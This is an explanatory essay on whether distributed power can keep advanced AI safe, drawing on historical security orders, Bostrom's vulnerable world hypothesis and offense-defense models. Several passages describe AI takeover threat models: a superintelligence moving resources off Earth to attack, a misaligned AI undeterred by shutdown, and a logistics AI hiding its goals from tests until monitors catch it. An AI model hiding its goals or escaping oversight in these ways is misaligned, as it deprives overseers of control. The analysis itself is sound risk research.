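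### Leaving the monitored field

All of this assumes that attackers stay where others can watch them and hit back. The AI safety researcher Seth Herd doubts that a superintelligence would. It, or the person controlling it, might first move some of its resources underground or into space, where robots could build more robots and factories and the hidden economy would grow exponentially. It could attack once it had a weapon nobody else had anticipated, and copies of it would survive any retaliation. In the deterrence inequality, p and L would both be close to zero.

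When Herd raised this in an online discussion, someone replied that defenders could grow exponentially too, so the balance need not change. Herd answered that the most ruthless actor would probably start first, because decent governments would hesitate to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, into an arms factory. He also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, since releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it, though he grants that the overall balance is unknown.

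A hidden economy that starts at a thousandth of its rivals' size and doubles every month would overtake them in about ten months if they don't grow, and in about eleven if they double every year. But the monthly doubling is an assumption, and the first machines have to come from Earth, where rockets, mining equipment and large numbers of chips are visible. Inspectors would have the best chance of stopping the project before it left Earth, and very little chance afterward.

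Herd allows that deterrence might work among AIs closer to the human level, or if everyone agreed not to build a superintelligence. Any deterrence would therefore last only until someone built one. Inspections and threats could help enforce such an agreement, but they might be unable to contain a superintelligence if the agreement failed.

### Actors that nobody can deter

Deterrence also fails against anyone with nothing to lose, such as a small group that nobody can locate, attackers who would welcome their own deaths, or a misaligned AI that expects its developers to shut it down whatever it does. Defenders have to make sure that attacks from any of these fail.

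Careless developers are a different case. They have plenty to lose, but the threat of a catastrophe won't deter them because they don't believe their AI is dangerous. Rules about visible conduct can still influence them. A company may doubt that its AI could escape, but it knows whether it ran the required safety test and whether its customers and chip suppliers will leave if it didn't.

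## Past security orders without a dominant power

States, villages and network engineers have all kept their peers in check without a ruler, sometimes for centuries. Their history is the best available evidence of how long such arrangements last and what ends them.

### How often balances of power have held

According to balance-of-power theory, states will block any state that is about to dominate them, by building up their own strength or forming alliances. Kenneth Waltz, its most influential defender, thought this held in every period of history, but nearly all the evidence came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory on other state systems. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), has case studies from ancient Assyria to early modern East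 Asia, and in many of them one state ended up dominating the rest.

In the book's larger sample of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and Europe was exceptional in having no single dominant power, according to Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019). The political scientist Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four volumes on the subject, concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version, in which states resist domination but often fail to prevent it, might still hold.

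Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why resistance to a rising power fails. Stopping it benefits everyone, so each state is tempted to leave the work to others, or to join the winner for a share of the spoils. When several states are ambitious, it can be unclear which is the real danger, and an alliance that weakens one may make it easier for another to dominate. States could also copy a rival's successful reforms, but these usually hurt powerful people at home, who block them.

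The book also describes how expansion helps to preserve a balance by drawing in new powers from a system's edges, as Europe's did with Russia and the United States. Today's state system already covers the whole planet, so no outside country is left to join and restore the balance. New AI developers could still help to preserve a balance, if they could get enough chips.

### How Qin conquered the Warring States

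In ancient China, a balance of power among states lasted for centuries and then collapsed. The political scientist Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), dates the system from 656 BC, when the state of Qi led an alliance against its southern rival Chu. Over the next three centuries, five states tried to dominate the others, but the other states stopped them through alliances and war. Aggression was easy to notice because armies crossed borders openly.

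Qin, a weak state on the western edge, began a series of reforms in 356 BC. It gave land to registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, conscripted them, and replaced aristocratic officials with people chosen on merit. Most of these ideas came from rivals, especially Wei, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers before the reforms and 51 of the 95 after them.

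Other states allied in response to only eight of those 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three defeated Qin, but not decisively. Its six main rivals were often busy fighting one another, as they did in 27 of the 95 wars. For decades Qi looked more dangerous than Qin. Qin became the obvious threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC, and by then most of the others were too weak to stop it.

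Qin also used deception to break up alliances against it. In 312 BC it offered Chu's king 600 li of territory to abandon his alliance with Qi, then handed over only 6. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander defeated Qin, so Qin bribed officials to spread a rumor that the commander wanted the throne of his own state, Wei. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Qin conquered its last six rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BC.

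Hui thinks neither this outcome nor Europe's was inevitable. European rulers hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, which left them too weak to conquer one another. Revolutionary France abandoned those practices, and Napoleon nearly conquered the continent. But France's innovations were so dramatic that everyone recognized the threat, while Qin's reforms had seemed like nothing new.

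Each of Qin's victories made the next one easier, which is worrying for AI. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research could gain strength in the same way, through steps that each look like ordinary competition. More encouragingly, the balance lasted about three centuries before Qin's reforms, longer than most distributed plans would need a balance to last before better defenses arrived.

### The Concert of Europe

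After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to manage Europe's conflicts together, and they admitted France in 1818. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) identifies four founding rules. The great powers gave themselves a special status. They would meet to settle disputes, favor conservative governments over revolutionary ones, and change borders only together or at least after consulting one another.

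The Concert had no permanent staff or army, so the members enforced the rules themselves. Müller (2019) describes how in *The Concert of Europe*. If a great power broke a rule, the others usually withdrew their support, and very occasionally they fought. Smaller states faced joint diplomatic protests, then naval demonstrations and, in extreme cases, invasion. No member had a veto, so a majority could put pressure on the offender. When Prussia quarreled with Switzerland over Neuchâtel, France and Britain mediated, and the Swiss kept the province in exchange for mostly symbolic concessions to the Prussian king.

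Scholars disagree about how long the Concert lasted. Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era* credits it with half a century of peace. Müller thinks it worked until the eve of the First World War. He counts no wars between great powers from 1815 to 1854 or from 1871 to 1914, and says the wars in between, over Crimea and the unification of Italy and Germany, did not spread across the continent. The members met most often between 1849 and 1869, which Müller takes as a sign of how hard they worked to contain those wars. But it also suggests that meetings could not stop a great power that had decided to fight.

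It is also hard to know how much of the peace the Concert caused. After two decades of war, the great powers might have avoided another one without it. Some realists, who explain international politics by power and national interest, think the Concert was little more than rhetoric. Lascurettes replies that leaders spoke and acted quite differently from what realist theory predicts, and that they were trying to replace balance-of-power diplomacy.

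Müller blames the end of the Concert of Europe partly on an arms race it could not control. Industry kept producing new weapons, growing populations supplied mass armies, and each state's military preparations frightened the others. Russia, which was behind in technology, proposed limits, but other powers resisted, notably Britain, which wanted freedom to act overseas. He also suspects that decades of successful crisis diplomacy had made people complacent by 1914.

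The Concert of Europe spread power among five states but left everyone else with little say. Its members suppressed Polish independence and divided up colonies. A club of leading AI states or companies could keep its own members in check and still treat the rest of the world in much the same way.

### Nuclear deterrence since 1945

When nuclear weapons arrived, several scientists and thinkers concluded that only a central authority could prevent disaster. Convergence Analysis recounts that Bertrand Russell wanted an international body with the sole right to make atomic bombs, and suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to impose one, through one or two short wars if necessary. Einstein also wanted a world government, but he rejected preventive war because even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. Edward Teller, who later helped invent the hydrogen bomb, supported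 world government too.

No single power dominated the world during the Cold War, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nuclear deterrence did not prevent smaller clashes between nuclear powers, such as the Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were not the main cause of the peace between the superpowers, because the memory of the Second World War would have deterred both sides anyway.

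Each nuclear power deters attacks itself by threatening to retaliate, and relies on radar and satellites to detect them. These warning systems have nearly caused wars, as have crises in which commanders lost contact with their governments.

- On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. By several accounts its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
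- On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training program into the live system.
- On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five.
- On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a launch.

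In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented many more accidents and false warnings in American nuclear forces, including several during the Cuban missile crisis.

Published estimates of the yearly nuclear risk vary widely. In 2008 the cryptographer Martin Hellman put the yearly chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at between 0.02% and 0.5%. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modeled nuclear war between the United States and Russia caused by false alarms and estimated a chance of roughly 0.02% to 7% a year. Experts surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 gave an average 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, or about 3.4% a year. No such attack occurred in that period. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert in its study saw a 5% chance of a nuclear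 catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2045, or about 0.25% a year.

These estimates cover different events, so they contradict one another less than they seem to. Even so, after eight decades of study, experts can't say whether the yearly risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in thirty. Supporters of a distributed AI plan should expect to be at least as uncertain about the risk of their plan.

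### Why non-proliferation leaned on two superpowers

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the reason, but it has no enforcement body of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

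Much of the pressure on countries not to build nuclear weapons came from Washington and Moscow. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to give up their weapons programs. The Soviet Union kept its Eastern European allies from building bombs. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the site. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the arrangement in 2015 as collusion between the superpowers, which were rivals in most things but both wanted fewer nuclear states.

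This success is therefore only limited evidence that many equal actors can enforce a ban. The success was also incomplete. South Africa went on to build six bombs in secret before dismantling them. Inspectors in Iraq visited only the sites the government had declared, and did not discover how large its secret program was until after the 1991 Gulf War. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

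Nuclear weapons are also easier to control than AI. Convergence Analysis points out that building them takes the resources of a state and that satellites and inspectors can often detect the work, at least in peacetime. Most of the technology is useful only for destruction, so a country loses less by giving it up than by giving up advanced AI. A thief can also copy a trained model, which is impossible with a warhead.

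### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty but expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a program with tens of thousands of employees. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise.

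The most visible clue came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team to the city. In 1994 the team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

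Western governments learned the scale of the program only in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow in private, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia suffered little public punishment, and visits to its military laboratories never took place as planned.

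The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force, and most countries seem to obey it, though this may be more because germs are unreliable weapons than because countries fear getting caught. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose military and commercial secrets.

### Internet security without a ruler

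The Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, using a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. It infected millions of machines whose owners had not installed the update. Each day, the infected computers generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for new instructions. Whoever wrote the worm could take control of the computers by registering just one of these addresses.

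Volunteers from security companies, universities and internet registries, who called themselves the Conficker Working Group, worked out the lists of addresses in advance and began registering them first. Microsoft joined them and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to Conficker's creators. The group had no legal authority, so it relied on personal contacts and on companies that wanted a working internet.

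In March 2009 the authors released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across about 110 top-level domains, most belonging to individual countries. With help from ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, the group persuaded nearly all the registries to block their share. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day, so if defenders had missed one address each day, about 1% of the machines would have reached it that day, and about 26% would have reached at least one within a month.

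The Rendon Group reviewed the effort for the US Department of Homeland Security. The volunteers thought their greatest success was keeping the authors from using most of the infected machines. Their greatest failure was that they could not clean those machines, which was up to the owners, and millions of computers were still infected in 2010. The new version could also pass instructions directly from one infected computer to another, which got around the blocked addresses. In April 2009 the authors used this route to install spam software and fake antivirus programs on some machines. Police did not catch the authors while the volunteers were at work.

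The volunteers were fairly lucky. The attackers never used the worm for anything very destructive, and the address system had a few hundred gatekeepers who could block a name. An AI model running on stolen hardware may not depend on any such gatekeeper. If it does, perhaps on a cloud company or a payment service, the case suggests that private firms can organize worldwide in weeks without waiting for governments.

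### Ostrom's commons

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who share a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation system. She showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that some communities had managed such a resource for centuries by making and enforcing their own rules. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless a government controlled it or somebody owned it.

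In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. Villagers could easily count cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. In the irrigation systems around Valencia, farmers took water in turn. The next farmer in line had good reason to watch the one before, so monitoring took almost no effort.

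Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements had clear boundaries and let the people who had to follow the rules help change them. Monitors were either users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offenses, because a harsh penalty might drive out someone who broke a rule in a bad year. Users also had cheap ways to settle disputes, and governments at least let them organize. These communities weren't entirely free of outside authority, and in several of her California groundwater cases, users depended on courts to make their agreements binding.

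The cases Ostrom studied each involved between 50 and 15,000 people, who lived in one country and depended heavily on a shared resource. Most of them knew their neighbors and expected to stay. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues listed what makes global problems harder. There are many more participants, with less in common, and change is faster. International agreements usually need the consent of every country they bind. And people have only one planet, so they can't apply the lessons of a global failure elsewhere.

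AI developers meet some of her conditions. A few companies train the most capable models, their researchers often know one another, and people move between the companies. These companies could plausibly set rules, watch one another and punish small violations early. The same approach would not work for millions of people running downloaded models, because the group has no clear boundary and hardly any of its members would notice what the others did.

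### What carries over to AI

The table compares the six cases on the points that matter most for AI.

| Order | Main participants | Time to respond | Could others see violations? | Worst likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warring States | 7 states | Years | Invasions, yes; bribery, rarely | Conquest |
| Concert of Europe | 5 great powers | Weeks or months | Usually | A continental war |
| Nuclear deterrence | 2 states, later 9 | Minutes after a launch | A launch, yes; secret programs, sometimes | Hundreds of millions dead |
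| Biological weapons ban | Over 180 states | Years | Rarely | A pandemic |
| Conficker | About 110 registries | Days | Yes | Millions of hijacked computers |
| Ostrom's commons | 50 to 15,000 people | Days to a season | Usually | A ruined pasture or fishery |

The precedents offer the least guidance on speed. Qin took 135 years to go from its first reforms to its final conquest, and its rivals still responded jointly only eight times. Nuclear deterrence leaves only minutes to respond after a launch, but the underlying technology has changed slowly. Since the 1960s, each superpower has had missiles that the other could not reliably stop, and a treaty limited missile defenses from 1972 to 2002. Rapid AI progress could end that stability.

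Forethought suggests that if the first project to build AGI seemed about to dominate the world, rival countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until the project shared its model. That would be a balancing alliance like the ones against Qin, except that governments might have only months to form it. Müller expects innovations to spread too quickly for any one state to become overwhelmingly powerful. His view fits the narrow gap between today's leading AI companies, but may not fit a company whose AI is rapidly improving itself.

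An arrangement like the Concert of Europe could cover the few companies and governments able to train the strongest models. Like the Concert, it could operate without a veto, so that members could act against one of their own. But once somebody publishes or steals a model, there are too many participants for this kind of diplomacy. Nuclear non-proliferation had no comparable problem, because a country that wanted a bomb had to build its own.

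AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones in how easily it can be hidden, since dangerous work inside a data center can pass for normal business, much as the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat passed for a vaccine maker. The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. If each of 30,000 employees had independently had a 0.01% chance per year of exposing the program, the chance of exposure in the first year would have been 95%. But the employees lived in a police state, with their families at risk and no safe way to speak, and they kept the secret for far longer. Legal protection and safe channels for AI workers would help, but the countries most likely to hide a project are also the least likely to provide them.

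The best of these orders also learned from their failures. Villagers in Ostrom's cases adjusted their penalties, the Concert resumed its work after the Crimean War, and the Conficker volunteers got better organized after each new version of the worm. AI developers can likewise learn from thefts, outages and minor escapes, but not from a catastrophe that ends civilization.

Of these cases, only nuclear deterrence has had to go decades without a failure on anything like that scale. It has done so partly because people such as Arkhipov and Petrov doubted apparent signs of an attack and had a few minutes to act on their doubts. Governments that let AI systems detect a rival's violation and respond automatically would act faster but lose that safeguard.

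## Technologies that attackers can use and defenders cannot stop

Nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

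He thinks secrecy would have failed. A government that banned nuclear physics would have had to close university departments without explaining why, and some of the physicists it dismissed would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have been almost as hopeless. In his optimistic version of the story, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes and execute anyone who has forbidden materials.

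### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

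- States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Today's world has all three features, and most distributed plans would keep them. But Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. A distributed plan could therefore prevent an existential catastrophe and still leave the world vulnerable in his sense. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

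He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Where the danger comes from | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Anyone can cause mass destruction | Extremely reliable policing |
| 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
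| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A hidden danger that even a well-coordinated world overlooks | More caution and testing |

A race to superintelligence could be a type 2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. But most of the debate about distributed plans concerns type 1, because wide access to AI could put new weapons within many people's reach.

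### How access multiplies the danger

Suppose that each of N people with access to a weapon has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ.

| People with access | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance that one succeeds if defenders stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
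| 100 million | 100 | Almost certain | 63% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

If defenses stop 99% of attempts, a weapon is fairly safe when a million people can use it, but not when a hundred million can. AI could move a weapon down this table by replacing skills that few people have. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

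The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them. People's decisions also aren't really independent, since one attack can inspire others.

The number of attacks needed also matters. A homemade nuclear bomb destroys one city, so devastating civilization would take hundreds of attackers, though they wouldn't need to coordinate. A single release of a sufficiently deadly virus could be enough. Bostrom thinks most cities would survive if a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same team could make a virus that killed billions.

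Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help surprisingly little. Suppose we know only that devastation takes between one and 10,000 attackers, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then lower the chance of devastation by only about 7.5 percentage points, because halving is a change of about 0.3 powers of ten and the range covers four. Bostrom gives a similar estimate of 5% to 10%.

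### Why Bostrom considers policing and global governance

If nobody can block the weapon, deter every attacker or remove the materials, the police have to stop attackers while they are still preparing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious activity. He calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

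A system for identifying attackers would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would attack, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every attacker. Bostrom suspects that if a few cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

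Every state would need such a system, because a virus released in one country could kill people everywhere. Some states would refuse, perhaps because their constitutions protect privacy, so Bostrom concludes that the world might also need a way to compel them. A global institution could do this, or a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency, and either would be a securing actor.

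He doesn't claim that, all things considered, the world should build these things. He acknowledges the dangers of despotism and lock-in, and adds that stronger control within states could worsen conflict between them.

Waiting for a clear warning before building a surveillance system is also risky. A laboratory might publish a result that looks harmless, and a week later a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. Governments could then have only hours or days to respond, which is too little time to build the system. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but someone might later turn it on for other purposes. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it operates, which would give the policing some of the safeguards of a distributed plan.

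### When more investment favors defense

A weapon that looks unstoppable today may not stay that way. Buterin's program assumes that building defenses can make a vulnerable world less vulnerable, and Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability ends once protection becomes good and cheap enough. But Bostrom says that developing protective technology first isn't a solution by itself if attackers still have the advantage once technology is fully mature.

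Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, explain why the advantage can change sides as both sides invest more. In their model of hacking, a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D of them, both at random. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender misses. If each side finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 usable flaws, and if each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls to 9, and if each finds all 100, none are left. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, but eventually the defender finds nearly every flaw.

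Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where only a large army can guard a whole border. They list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern.

- A defender who fully protects a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a poorly protected point.
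- An attack fails overall if it fails at every point, and a breakthrough at one point is enough for some success.

They think defense against drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defense probably doesn't. They leave attacks with pathogens to future research. Ordinary airborne diseases might meet the conditions if nearly every building had effective air treatment, which is far from the case today.

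This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from today's weak defenses that defense can never win. It doesn't refute Bostrom, because a technology that defenders can't stop even with full protection fails the first condition. The hacking model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If AI keeps inventing new kinds of weapons, defenders may never finish defending against the old ones.

Defenses that only partly reduce the attacker's advantage might make states worse off for a while. In a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm, *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that an intermediate offensive advantage is worse for both states than a very large one, because deterring attacks is expensive and the wars that do happen are large. However, this argument depends on wars being short and doing relatively little damage when offense is very strong, which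 wouldn't be true of wars fought with a weapon that kills most people.

### The single domain theorem

A common answer to imperfect defenses is to layer them like slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Otto Barten and Sammy Martin recommend this approach against an AI capable of taking over the world, but warn that it can fail. Their "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defense fails if attackers can win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover. For example, a defender with excellent computer security but no defense against engineered viruses could still lose.

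Barten and Martin rate who currently has the advantage in each domain, and call the ratings speculative.

| Domain | Current balance |
|---|---|
| Biological attack | Strongly favors attackers |
| Hacking | Moderately favors attackers |
| Manipulation of whole populations | Unclear, perhaps favors attackers |
| Manipulation of individuals | Unclear, depends on the situation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation |
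| Control of economic activity | Uncertain |

The theorem is true almost by definition. If winning in biology is sufficient for a takeover, an attacker who wins in biology can take over. The theorem doesn't show whether winning in any domain is sufficient, and an attacker who is better than the defenders at something may still fail to complete an attack.

Suppose a hostile AI has designed a virus that no medicine can treat. It still has to persuade or pay someone to make the virus, get the materials past suppliers' checks and have someone release it. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each of these three steps, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. Defenses against fraud and hacking can still stop the attack, even though medicine can't treat the virus. Similarly, in Barten and Martin's own story, a logistics AI hides its goals from its developers' tests, but separate monitoring systems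 detect its unusual network traffic and use of computing power, and people shut it down in time.

The theorem still poses a problem for defenders. If the AI had six independent routes to a takeover, each with a 12.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 55% of the time. So defenders should look for steps that many routes share, such as getting computing power or recruiting human helpers.

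The theorem also doesn't show that the world needs a securing actor. If nothing can stop a weapon once someone has it, a world government can't stop it either. Both kinds of plan would have to keep people from getting the weapon, and they differ in who does this.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse both. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but researchers have made some mirror-image molecules, and a few hoped to build a whole mirror cell.

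In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might get past much of the immune defense of people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species. They thought making one was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

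They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support such research, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not want to restrict work on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines.

Researchers have shown some restraint. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists behind the warning, had already given up her work toward a mirror cell after studying the risks. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed what work should be off limits, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

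Funders can withhold money from research on mirror bacteria, universities can refuse to host it, and governments can ban it within their borders, but none of them can stop it everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological weapons of any origin, including mirror bacteria, but it permits peaceful research and has no inspectors. A determined government or wealthy donor could therefore continue the work, especially in secret.

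The response to mirror life so far is encouraging for distributed plans, but mirror life is an unusually easy case, with three advantages that advanced AI lacks. Experts recognized the danger years before anyone could create mirror bacteria, only a few laboratories have the necessary skills, and hardly anyone would lose much money by giving up the bacteria.

Voluntary restraint also gets weaker as more laboratories become able to make mirror bacteria. One reason is what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. Even if everybody means well, the group that most underestimates the danger can act alone. If each of ten laboratories had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that mirror bacteria were safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40%. With fifty laboratories, it would be about 92%.

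Filters and ultraviolet light should work against mirror life because they don't depend on the handedness of molecules, and some antibiotics might work too. These measures could protect people indoors. But nobody can filter the air over every field and forest, so defenders couldn't protect every point, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires them to do. Prevention is much more promising than treatment here, even for someone who generally prefers defense to policing.

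### What a distributed order could still do

Refuges need the least central power, because any country can build one without asking the others. A sealed shelter with filtered air and several years of food could keep some people alive through a pandemic. This might prevent extinction, even if billions of people died. A refuge from mirror bacteria would have to last much longer, since the bacteria might never disappear from the environment. Refuges might also be less effective against a hostile superintelligence, because it could look for the survivors.

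Delay requires no central power either, but everyone capable of developing the technology has to agree to wait. It is most useful early on. Bostrom points out that a dangerous biological technique may at first require special equipment and training, so screening the staff of a few laboratories could delay misuse by several years. Defenders would have to prepare during that time, because the technique will probably get easier.

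Controlling scarce inputs takes somewhat more authority. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. The countries where those companies operate could require this through ordinary national law. But this arrangement would give the companies considerable power, and it works only while the inputs stay scarce, so it wouldn't stop someone from making a weapon out of glass and batteries.

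Mutual inspection also needs no world authority, but it works best for projects that need large buildings, rare materials or many employees. Inspectors would struggle to find a small team using common equipment. To look for one, they would have to search almost everywhere, which would require the kind of surveillance that distributed plans are meant to avoid.

That leaves local enforcement, in which each state polices its own territory. If one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, nearly every state has to do this well. If 195 states each have an independent 99% chance of preventing an attack, the chance that all of them succeed is only 14%. If each state's chance is 99.9%, it rises to 82%. The weakest states would need money, training and perhaps outside police, and some governments might refuse all three.

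Using AI for enforcement wouldn't remove these limits. Barten and Martin point out that an AI defending people has to obey the law, while a hostile AI can steal money and take over other people's computers. A private security AI might have little legal power outside its clients' systems. A police AI could act only within its own country and after someone had broken a law. An army's AI could start a war by acting abroad. But lawful defenders have advantages too, including public trust and help from the authorities.

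If a state won't police a weapon that could kill everyone, other states may have to force it to do so. They could act as a coalition with no permanent leader, but for that one technology the coalition would have a securing actor's power. A distributed plan might accept this as a narrow exception, as long as the coalition couldn't easily extend its power to anything else.

### Whether dangerous weapons justify concentrated power

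Some people who worry about AI-designed weapons think a narrow exception would not be enough. They expect superintelligence to invent several cheap weapons that no one can afford to defend against, and say that one such weapon is enough to defeat a plan based on wide access. Deterrence can't replace the missing defenses, because it works only among a few actors who can identify one another. Policing the materials for every possible weapon might take more surveillance than policing the AI that designs them.

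They conclude that somebody has to restrict the most capable AI itself. As training gets cheaper, more groups will be able to build such an AI, so the enforcer needs either ever more surveillance or an early, decisive lead. It also has to be too strong for anyone to deter it from enforcing the rules. They expect the enforcers in practice to be the United States and China, acting together or separately.

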